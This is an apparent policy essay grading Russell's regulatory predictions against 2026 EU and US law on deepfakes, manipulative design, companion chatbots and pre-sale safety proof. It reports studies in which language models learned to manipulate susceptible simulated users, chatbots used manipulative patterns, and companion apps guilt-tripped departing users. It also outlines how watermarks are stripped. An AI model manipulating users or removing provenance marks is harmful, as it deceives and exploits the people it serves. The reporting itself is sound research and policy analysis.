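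Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to ensure that software can detect synthetic images, audio, video and text as artificial. *EU AI Act Transparency Obligations*, a guide by the law firm Sidley, explains that the duty doesn't apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or that leave the meaning of the input largely unchanged. The duty therefore covers a program that writes summaries but not a spellchecker.

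Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires deployers, meaning those who use an AI system professionally, to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. An advertisement showing an invented film star drinking coffee would be a deepfake only if viewers could take her for an existing person. The law firm Sidley cites a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower as an image that needs no label. An obviously satirical or artistic work needs only a discreet notice that doesn't spoil it. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

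The EU AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves a large gap because it excludes anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional purpose. For example, a man who fakes a recording of his neighbour out of spite has no duty under the Act to label it.

The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 June 2026 to show companies how to comply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), providers who sign must use several layers of marking. One is signed metadata, a record attached to the file that shows its origin and reveals tampering. Another is an invisible watermark, a pattern in the content that software can find and people don't notice. For deployers, the code sets rules on visible labels and provides free icons.

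Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026) says that signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance once the authorities have assessed it favourably, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate. This advantage is limited, because the European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states in its recitals that such codes create no legal presumption of compliance. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it can issue binding common rules instead.

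Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to add marks. The original proposal would have given them until February 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2026). According to Reed Smith, nobody has to mark content from before August, so many unmarked fakes will stay online.

Marking AI-generated text has caused the loudest complaints. A language model picks each word at random from several likely ones, and a company can bias that choice slightly so that a detector can later recognise the pattern. Anthropic explained in August 2026 how it does this with Claude's output, and some users were angry. On Techdirt's *deepfakes* page, the technology writer Mike Masnick argued that marking mostly burdens people who use the tools properly. He also thought Anthropic's marking looked broader than the law required. His objection is much weaker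 for recordings, since few honest users need an undetectable copy of someone else's voice.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed its own marking law, SB 942, in 2024. It requires providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and audio that identify the provider, the system and the time of creation. They must also offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether their system made a file. The law does not cover text. Providers must offer a visible label, but users may decline it, so California has no equivalent of the advertising agency's duty under Article 50(4). A provider that breaks the law can be fined $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

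SB 942 was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a second statute, AB 853, moved the date to 2 August, the day Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) quotes Governor Newsom's signing message, in which he called SB 942 well intentioned but warned of "implementation challenges" and asked the legislature to fix them before the new date.

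AB 853 also added duties for other companies. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must look for information about a file's origin and let users see it, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must offer a way to mark genuine recordings. National Law Review's *California's Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026) advises companies to work out which of these dates apply to their products.

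The platform duty may be the most useful part, because marks are of little use if the sites that host a video remove or ignore them.

### Whether marks survive and viewers listen

In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a fake video, made with OpenAI's Sora and carrying signed metadata, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, in a description they had to open. Neither the AI Act's marking duty nor California's platform rule applied yet, so the test shows how platforms behave without those requirements.

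A watermark survives copying better than metadata does, but a determined person can usually remove it. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman, Francati and colleagues, 2023) describes a general way to do this. The attacker needs one program that makes small random changes to a text or picture and another that checks whether the result is still as good. He repeats the changes, discarding every version that is worse, until the content differs so much from the original that the watermark is gone. He doesn't need the secret key or any knowledge of how the watermark works. Kassis and Hengartner (2025) built a practical attack on image watermarks, *UnMarker*, which left even the most resistant kind detectable in only 43 percent of cases.

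Someone planning a fraud can also run a freely downloadable model with the marking switched off. A missing mark is therefore almost no evidence that a recording is real, though a mark is good evidence that it is fake.

Visible labels have a different weakness, because people can be influenced by a video even when they know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants relied on the confession when they judged the person, although a warning had told them that the video was fake. Some did so even though they believed the warning. Gallegos and colleagues similarly found that labels on AI-written political messages did not make them less persuasive.

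Labels also make people doubt things that are true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, found that people rated headlines as less accurate when they carried the label, whether the headlines were true or false. The study tested headlines rather than videos, but the result is a reason to be careful with laws that require labels on harmless edits.

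If viewers can hold a recorded confession against someone even when they know it is fake, labeling the recording doesn't undo the harm. The penalties Russell proposes would at least give people a reason not to make it.

### Intimate images

Legislators have acted most strongly against sexual fakes. The Digital Omnibus added a prohibition to Article 5 of the AI Act, and this prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel prohibition covers child sexual abuse material.

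A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

- The system is intended to make such material, as with the "nudifier" apps that undress people in ordinary photographs.
- The material is a foreseeable and repeatable result of how the system works, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

The second rule matters more for large companies because it covers general image generators with poor filters. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The ban excludes cartoonish depictions and edits that don't make an existing picture more revealing. The European Union defends the ban in the recitals as a justified limit on free expression, partly because it covers only realistic depictions and spares providers who take reasonable precautions. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover (Euronews,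 2026), and national authorities can take a product off the market.

A teenager who uses AI at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate is probably not a deployer, because the exclusion for personal use also applies here. The EU deals with such people through Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women, which requires member states to make it a crime to fake sexual material of a person and publish it without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Member states have until June 2027 to pass the necessary laws.

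American law has focused on individuals from the start. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to fakes in July 2019, three months before *Human Compatible* came out. Texas now punishes anyone who knowingly produces or distributes a sexual deepfake without the subject's consent, which is almost exactly what Russell described. California's AB 621 lets victims sue people who intentionally share such material. It also covers companies that provide services to a deepfake pornography site and don't stop within 30 days of receiving evidence, according to Latham & Watkins.

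Congress also passed the Take It Down Act in 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In its review of 2025, MultiState expected bills in 2026 to target AI platforms, payment processors and hosting services as well as individual creators.

Russell's comparison with secret telephone recordings fits sexual fakes well, because the case depends on whether the victim consented and a court needn't judge anyone's politics. The supreme courts of Illinois, Minnesota and Vermont have upheld laws against sharing genuine intimate images without consent. The courts' reasoning doesn't fully apply to fakes, which disclose no private fact, but the harm to the victim is much the same.

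### Election fakes

By July 2026, 31 states had laws on faked election content, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Most allow a fake if it carries a disclaimer, and many apply only in the 90 days before an election. Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas prohibit deceptive fakes even with a disclaimer. The Texas law dates from 2019 and applies in the 30 days before an election. Maryland's took effect on 1 June 2026. It also directs the state's election administrator to act on credible reports of misinformation, according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms*.

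California passed one of the broadest laws, AB 2839, but lost a court challenge to it. The law prohibited realistic fakes that showed candidates or officials doing or saying things they hadn't, if the fake was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also covered fake depictions of ballots and voting machines, and anyone who received the material could sue. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies with AI, challenged the law together with the satirical website The Babylon Bee and another humorist.

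In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez struck down the whole law. He applied strict scrutiny, under which a restriction on speech survives only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. He agreed that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest. The law failed for these reasons:

- It punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that helped one, which he called discrimination by viewpoint.
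- Candidates could post fakes of themselves with a disclaimer, and broadcasters had gentler rules too, while others faced a ban.
- It went beyond defamation because it covered harm that was merely likely, including harm to "electoral prospects".
- It went beyond fraud because nobody had to have relied on the fake or suffered an injury.
- Its terms were too vague, and it restricted more speech than necessary.

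The court ruled against the law despite its exception for satire, because satirists had to attach a disclaimer, which often stops a joke from being funny. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In *Brief of Professor Russell L. Weaver as Amicus Curiae* (Weaver, 2026), the law professor Russell Weaver urged the judges to uphold the ruling.

Earlier that month, Judge Mendez had struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove election fakes that users reported (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). That law failed on a different ground. A lawyer in the case, quoted by Legal Newsline, said it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

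A court also struck down Hawaii's election law under the First Amendment, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). In July 2026, Hawaii banned deepfakes in advertisements without the subject's consent, and this ban is not limited to elections.

A federal court blocked Montana's law more narrowly on 16 September 2026. The law required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content, as MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, explains that Judge Susan Watters stopped the state from enforcing it against a former legislator and one political committee but left it in force for everyone else. Manney (2026), in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, a commentary on a conservative website, attributes the order to viewpoint discrimination,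 the same fault that Judge Mendez found in California, so a disclaimer rule can also fail if it applies only to criticism.

In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban, without ruling that it was constitutional, and it has survived so far. She held that Kohls, who had also sued there, was not at risk because his videos were labelled as parody, and that the other plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long to seek the suspension.

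*Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) attributes much of the trouble to attempts to define AI. A narrow definition lets a liar tell the same lie with another tool, while a broad one covers ordinary photo editing. Russell's wording avoids this problem, because a "fictitious recording" can be made with any tool. But AB 2839 covered digitally altered media whether or not AI was used, and it still failed. A state law would be more likely to survive if it followed defamation and fraud law by requiring a knowing falsehood and actual harm, whichever candidate the falsehood favours.

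Even a well-written penalty for faking recordings of real people would miss some of what worries election officials. Powers Gardner and Cleland report that in California's June 2026 primary, people used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting and then alleged fraud. Altered footage of this kind can do as much damage as a fake recording of a candidate, and Russell's proposal doesn't cover it.

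Prosecutors sometimes rely on older laws. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary. *Deepfake Crackdowns* recounts that the Federal Communications Commission proposed a multi-million-dollar fine. The commission eventually fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, but for faking the caller's number rather than for imitating Biden's voice. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the state charges in 2025.

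### Other fakes

The law has changed least for fakes that are neither sexual nor electoral. In 2024 the athletic director of a high school near Baltimore used AI to make a recording in which the principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The principal received threats and needed police protection. Maryland had no offence that fitted what the director had done, so he was convicted of disturbing the operation of a school and sentenced to four months in jail. Article 50(4) might not have covered him in Europe either, if he acted out of a private grudge.

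Two states have since passed broader laws. In April 2025, New Jersey made it a crime to create or share a deceptive recording in order to commit another offence, such as harassment, and let victims sue. Pennsylvania made digital forgery an offence in July, but only where there is intent to defraud or injure. Both laws are narrower than Russell's proposal, which doesn't mention intent, but their intent requirements make them more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge.

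France combines labelling with punishment. Its criminal code punishes anyone who publishes an AI-made imitation of a person's image or words without consent, unless the fake is obvious or labelled. The maximum penalty for publishing one online is two years in prison and a €45,000 fine. A satirist can comply by adding a notice, and nobody has to decide whether the content is true. American courts might well object to requiring the notice, but the French law is closer to the general penalty Russell had in mind than anything the EU has adopted.

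### The grades

| Penalty for making a fictitious recording | EU | US states |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate fakes | Enacted in part | Enacted |
| Election fakes | Never tried | Enacted in part |
| Other fakes | Never tried | Enacted in part |

The EU falls short on intimate fakes because its ban is aimed at companies and professional users, and the criminal laws against individuals are not due until June 2027. For other fakes, the EU requires labels, which is a different duty from the one proposed, and no draft EU regulation has included a general penalty for making such fakes. National laws such as France's don't affect the EU's grade.

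State laws on election fakes are graded *partial* because most allow fakes that carry a disclaimer, and many apply only in the last three months before a vote. The right to mental security is graded *never tried* in both the EU and the US. The closest law is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections but gives individuals no right to a truthful environment.

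## Bans on manipulative and addictive design

A right to mental security would protect people against false information, but true posts can also change what readers want. On page 252 of *Human Compatible*, Russell predicts that the technology industry will have to accept rules on how its products interact with people, including a ban on designs that "consistently manipulate preferences or produce addictive behavior". He doesn't describe how a court would recognise such a design. On page 249, he notes that society already accepts businesses moulding people's preferences through advertising and even chemical addiction.

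### The click-through argument

Russell gives his reasoning for the prediction on pages 8–9. Social media companies design their algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell argues that changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict works better than showing them what they already like. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so moving a moderate user towards an extreme brings in more revenue. The algorithm can learn to do this by trial and error, without anyone at the company intending it. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

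The argument depends on how far ahead the algorithm optimises. An algorithm that maximises clicks over a long period is rewarded for changing users in ways that make later clicks easier to get, but one that only predicts the next click is not. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which Russell wrote with Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, simulated recommenders that optimise over a long period and found that they learned to shift users' preferences. Companies seldom publish how far ahead their systems optimise, so outsiders can't tell how much of the argument applies to a given feed.

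Experiments with real users give mixed support to the idea that feed algorithms change people's political views. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, studied more than 23,000 Facebook users around the 2020 US election and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the site, but their political attitudes didn't change measurably. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, an experiment with about 5,000 users, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions on some issues in a conservative direction. Switching it off did not move them back, probably because they kept following accounts they had started following while it was on. If so, the Facebook experiment may have come too late to detect an effect,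 because its participants had already used the algorithm for years.

Feeds that maximise engagement therefore hold people's attention, and at least one has changed some opinions. Neither experiment tested the distinctive part of Russell's claim, that users become more predictable. His remarks about fascism and NATO go far beyond the evidence.

Chatbots provide a closer match to what Russell described. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of those users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. The models learned to do this without being instructed to, although the users were artificial.

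### Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act

The EU's closest rule is Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which covers both providers and deployers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original draft covered only subliminal techniques and only systems intended to change behaviour. The European Parliament had manipulative and deceptive techniques added, and the final text also covers systems that distort behaviour without being intended to.

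An authority first has to identify a forbidden technique. The technique may be subliminal, such as an image shown too briefly to notice, or it may be "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain that a system can qualify if it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or was rewarded for using them in training. Russell's algorithm would meet this element.

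The technique must also aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. Material distortion means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make one they would not otherwise have made. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the affected group would react, and they need only show that the technique is capable of this effect.

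Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can fall on someone other than the user. The guidelines give more weight to harm that is lasting, affects many people or falls on children. An authority must also show that the three elements are connected, so harm from something else in the user's life doesn't count.

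Most recommendation feeds fail more than one part of this test. The guidelines treat personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and users have some control over it, and they treat personalised advertising similarly. They also exempt a music service that detects its listeners' emotions and picks songs to match, as long as it doesn't play them too many depressing ones. A video app that hides how it works has a weaker defence, but keeping someone up until two in the morning once would hardly count as significant harm. The Commission adds that authorities should read all the prohibitions narrowly, because they carry the Act's highest fines.

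Russell's mechanism also fits the second element badly. Suppose a feed spends two years turning a casual football fan into someone who watches betting tips every evening. Each time he opens the app, he makes the choice he now prefers, so it is hard to say which decision the feed impaired. The guidelines partly address this by counting effects on opinions and beliefs as well as purchases. But the article protects a person's decisions from interference, while Russell worried about interference with the preferences behind them.

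Article 5(1)(b) gives children more protection by prohibiting systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It requires significant harm but not an impaired decision. One of the Commission's examples is a game that studies how each child plays and gives unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive use. Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities, because anyone can be lonely, so only Article 5(1)(a) could cover an app that exploits lonely adults.

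### Enforcement in the EU

The prohibitions took effect eighteen months before the rules for enforcing them. The law firm Sorainen (2026) dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026. National authorities are responsible for most of the enforcement, and many governments were slow to appoint them. Marcelin (2026) found in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states in March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

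The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) considered whether to extend the prohibitions. Several respondents to its consultation had raised addictive design and AI companions. The Commission replied that Article 5 already covers the most harmful cases and that it would monitor the rest. Most member states saw no need for a change either, but said they had no practical cases to judge by.

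The EU has moved faster under the Digital Services Act, which prohibits online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. In February 2026 the Commission told TikTok that, in its preliminary view, the app's endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and personalised feed broke that law. The Commission does not have to show significant harm to a particular person under the Act. But the law covers platforms, and a companion app that only lets a user talk to a machine is usually not one.

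### Feeds for children in California and New York

American legislators have regulated social media feeds directly, but only for minors. California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024, makes it illegal to give a child an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. A feed counts as addictive, whatever its effect on users, if it selects or ranks other people's posts using information about the user or the user's device, with exceptions that include search results and accounts the user has chosen to follow. According to Project DISCO's *Case Note*, the duty at first covers only users the company actually knows are minors. From January 2027, companies must take steps to find out users' ages.

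New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, defines addictive feeds similarly and has the same exception for parental consent. It forbids notifications about these feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without that consent, and the attorney general can seek up to $5,000 per violation. Its requirements take effect 180 days after the attorney general finalizes the rules, which she proposed in September 2025.

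NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged California's law under the First Amendment, arguing among other things that choosing what to show people is speech. The Supreme Court had left that question open in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) for feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A district judge blocked California's limits on notifications but not the rule on feeds, and NetChoice appealed.

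In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit also left the feed rule in place. NetChoice had challenged every application of the rule at once, and Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* notes that the evidence didn't show how widely the rule applied across the internet. The court also found it too early to rule on the age checks. NetChoice won only on a default setting that would have hidden like counts from children.

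Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to suspend the law in three related cases in its *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (5 August 2026). California can therefore enforce the feed rule while the litigation continues, but none of these rulings is a final decision on whether a personalised feed is protected speech.

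### Companion apps and long goodbyes

Companion apps can hold on to users without a feed by putting emotional pressure on them when they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. On five of them, an average of 37 percent of replies used emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at a secret. PolyBuzz did this in 59 percent of cases and Chai in 13.5 percent. The sixth app, Flourish, never did, so the behaviour is a design choice.

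The same study then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones led participants to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as a neutral reply did. Participants mostly stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Some tactics also made them more inclined to stop using the app, though a company that measures success by session length would still conclude that the tactics work.

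General chatbots can behave in related ways. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including presenting themselves as the user's friend to keep the user coming back. Averaged across all six kinds, the models showed the behaviour in 48 percent of conversations. The prompts were written to elicit the behaviour, so the figure doesn't indicate how often ordinary users encounter it.

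An earlier version of SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots and disclosure, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to talk more. Legislators removed the clause before they passed the bill. Governor Newsom also vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept certain companion chatbots away from children. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that he said adolescents must learn to interact with AI safely.

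Other states adopted similar rules in 2026, also for minors. Idaho and Nebraska prohibit points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals if the operator intends them to increase a child's use. Washington's House Bill 2225 goes further and requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a list of "manipulative engagement techniques." These include excessive praise meant to prolong use, discouraging breaks, asking for purchases to keep the relationship going, and simulating loneliness, guilt or distress when a minor wants to end a conversation or delete an account. Oregon has similar rules.

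Suppose a user tells Leo, the companion character from the earlier example, that she is going to bed. Leo replies that it will be all alone until she returns and begs her to stay ten more minutes.

| Law | If she is 35 | If she is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) and (b), EU | Breach only if significant harm is likely | The same test, but easier to meet |
| SB 976, California | Not covered | Not covered, because Leo's reply is not a feed |
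| SAFE for Kids Act, New York | Not covered | Not covered, for the same reason |
| SB 243, California | No rule against the plea | No rule against the plea, but a break reminder every three hours |
| New York's companion law | No rule against the plea | No rule against the plea |
| Washington and Oregon, from January 2027 | Not covered | Breach, if the operator failed to take reasonable measures |

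Whether the EU ban applies depends mostly on what happens on other nights, because ten lost minutes of sleep are not a significant harm. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban can cover a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with suicide among the possible results, but it does not cover an app that is merely humanlike and engaging. Leo's plea could fit either kind of app, and the operator may not know which kind of user it is dealing with.

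Proving the harm would also be hard. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot most were also lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants largely chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

No US law in the table specifically protects the 35-year-old, but a state attorney general could argue that the plea is an unfair practice under general consumer law.

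### Telling manipulation from persuasion

Critics of such laws argue that no statute can separate manipulation from persuasion. A novelist ends a chapter on a cliffhanger, a shop announces that its sale ends tonight, and a friend asks a guest to stay for another drink. Each is trying to change what someone does by appealing to something other than reason. A law that covered these acts would cover most commerce and much of friendship, but if the law exempted them, a company could defend its product by describing it in the same terms.

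The Commission considers whether the influence is hidden, whether the person agreed to it and who benefits, and it intervenes only if the harm is significant. The test depends mainly on the harm requirement, because the other criteria leave a lot to judgement. The Future of Privacy Forum calls parts of the test highly subjective. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a company could also read the guidelines as permission to manipulate people without their knowledge, as long as it doesn't intend to harm them.

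American drafters have mostly avoided the problem by describing conduct. A court can determine whether a feed uses a child's data, or whether a chatbot claimed to be lonely when a child said goodbye, without a theory of manipulation. This has helped in litigation. NetChoice argued that the term "addictive feed" was vague and pejorative, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument, according to Hunton's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Addictive Social Media Feed Ban and Default Privacy Settings*. The same court was less favorable to California's design code for children's websites, which relied on phrases such as the "best interests of children". The privacy group EPIC expects newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina to do better because they omit the vague terms.

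Precise descriptions also have drawbacks. SB 976 restricts a personalised feed of piano lessons as much as one of dieting videos, and a company can replace a listed trick with an unlisted one. But a specific rule against pleading with someone who wants to leave is much easier to obey and enforce than a general ban on manipulation, and it restricts little that anyone would miss. The argument for limiting the rule to minors is weak, since De Freitas and colleagues ran their experiments on adults.

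### The grades

Russell's forecast is graded *enacted in part* for both the EU and the US states. Article 5 of the EU AI Act is in force and prohibits AI systems from manipulating people of any age, but it applies only where significant harm is likely and has no separate rule on addictive design. California's feed law is also in force, but it protects only minors and a parent can waive it. The Washington and Oregon chatbot rules come closest to what Russell predicted, but they had not taken effect by 5 December 2026 and don't protect adults. California's deletion of the rewards clause from SB 243 counts as rejecting that provision, but it doesn't change the states' grade because other states have since adopted similar rules.

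## Proof of safety before a system may be sold

Russell's template scheme would cover nearly all software. No one could sell a program or connect it to the internet unless its design had a proof of safety. On page 252, Russell also proposes mechanisms for reporting problems and updating software that behaves badly, codes of conduct for the profession, and courses to teach future programmers the relevant theorems.

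Proof of safety before sale depends on "provably beneficial" AI, Stuart Russell's term for machines that come with a mathematical guarantee, under stated assumptions, that they will serve people's preferences. In 2019 he had results for an idealised setting and a few early applications. In one application, a self-driving car at a four-way stop calculated that it could back up slightly to show human drivers that it wasn't going first. No regulator could turn that result into a condition for selling software.

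### Trials and proofs

The rule for medicines, which Russell uses as a comparison, is less demanding than his own. A drug company doesn't have to know why its product works if the product passes clinical trials. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled explanation of how it works. A template backed by a proof requires such an explanation. Lawmakers could have required trials of AI products in 2019 without waiting for new mathematics, but Russell didn't press for something like that until his Senate testimony four years later.

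The history of drug law supports Russell's fear that the software industry will resist regulation until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. In 1938, the US Congress began to require companies to show that a new medicine was safe before selling it, a year after a drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. In 1962, it began to require evidence that drugs work, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe.

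In a comment printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), Russell noted that the Chernobyl accident had also devastated the nuclear industry, and said he didn't want the same to happen to AI research.

### What can be proved in 2026

Russell and Tegmark have both worked on the science still needed to prove that an AI system is safe. In 2024 they wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a proof that would need a model of the world to predict the effects of the AI's actions, a mathematical specification of which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier to check that the AI stays within the specification.

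If an AI agent pays a customer's bills, a programmer can specify that it must never send money to an account the customer hasn't approved, and can prove that the surrounding software blocks such payments. It is much harder to specify and prove that the agent won't let the customer fall for a scam, because there is no agreed mathematical definition of a scam, and the proof would need a model of the world that includes the people who invent new ones.

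*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on agents built from language models, found that this translation step is a serious bottleneck. Methods that turn ordinary language into formal rules usually get the syntax right, but the rules often don't mean what the person meant, so a proof that an agent obeys them can give false assurance.

The survey also compared verification methods by whether they catch every unsafe plan, accept every safe one, scale, connect to real meanings and leave the agent useful. No method met all five criteria. Only monitors that check an agent's actions while it works have reached real products, and they look just one or a few steps ahead. In one experiment, blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions didn't reliably lead it to complete the task safely.

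Proof is more feasible for the ordinary software around a model. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) can guarantee that an agent reaches only approved systems or that a sensitive process stays isolated. Such proofs have required scarce experts and much labour, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that they remain rare in production systems. AI can now write both programs and proofs, so verification should require less expert labour. But a proof that an agent can use only the customer's bank account doesn't establish that it will use the account well.

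The research topics in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still include AI systems guaranteed to meet their specifications, so Russell's condition remains unmet seven years after he set it.

### From a hiring program to a CE mark

The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to show that their products conform to the law before they sell them, but it does not require a proof of safety. The Act extends a method the EU already used for toys, lifts and medical devices.

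Suppose a company in Lyon develops a program that ranks job applicants. Hiring is one of the Act's sensitive fields, so from 2 December 2027 the company will have to do the following before it sells a new system:

1. It sets up a process for managing risks, checks that its data are relevant and representative, and tests the program's accuracy.
2. It writes technical documentation and instructions, makes the program keep logs, and designs it so that a recruiter can overrule it.
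3. It checks its own documents and quality controls against the Act's requirements. The Act calls this step "internal control", and no outsider takes part.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the program in an EU database.

The CE mark, which also appears on kettles and toys, is the maker's declaration that the product complies with EU law, though people often mistake it for official approval. The company must keep monitoring the program after the sale and repeat the assessment if it changes the program substantially. A version already on sale before the deadline is exempt from the procedure unless the company later changes its design significantly.

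If the company instead sold software that recognises people by their faces, it could assess the software itself only if it had fully applied the relevant official standards. Otherwise it would need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays would generally need a notified body anyway, because EU medical device law requires one for most software of this kind. The same body would also check the program against the AI Act's requirements. It can examine the training data and refuse a certificate, without which the company can't sell the program. For the X-ray program, the Act's rules therefore come close to those for drugs, which Russell uses as a comparison.

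The rules for AI in products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus took AI built into machinery out of the high-risk regime, as Reed Smith explains, but kept AI in toys, lifts and medical devices under it. It also gave companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover some of the relief that small businesses get.

The EU postponed these duties mainly because the technical standards weren't ready, which supports Russell's remark that "safe and controllable" has no force until somebody defines the terms. Even a company that follows every standard shows only that it worked carefully and reduced the risks to an acceptable level, which is much less than proving its system safe.

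### Duties for the most powerful models

The company in Lyon may have built its program on another firm's large language model, which the AI Act regulates separately. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

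The provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will reach it;
- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents, and possible remedies, to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
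- protect the model and its hardware against theft and cyberattack.

A company usually plans its computing budget before training begins, so the Commission may hear about a model months before its release. But the company can release the model without waiting for the Commission to respond.

The voluntary Code of Practice for these models, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds a requirement for companies that sign its safety chapter. They must send the AI Office a report on each new model, normally before its release, explaining why the risks are acceptable. They don't need the office to agree with the report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

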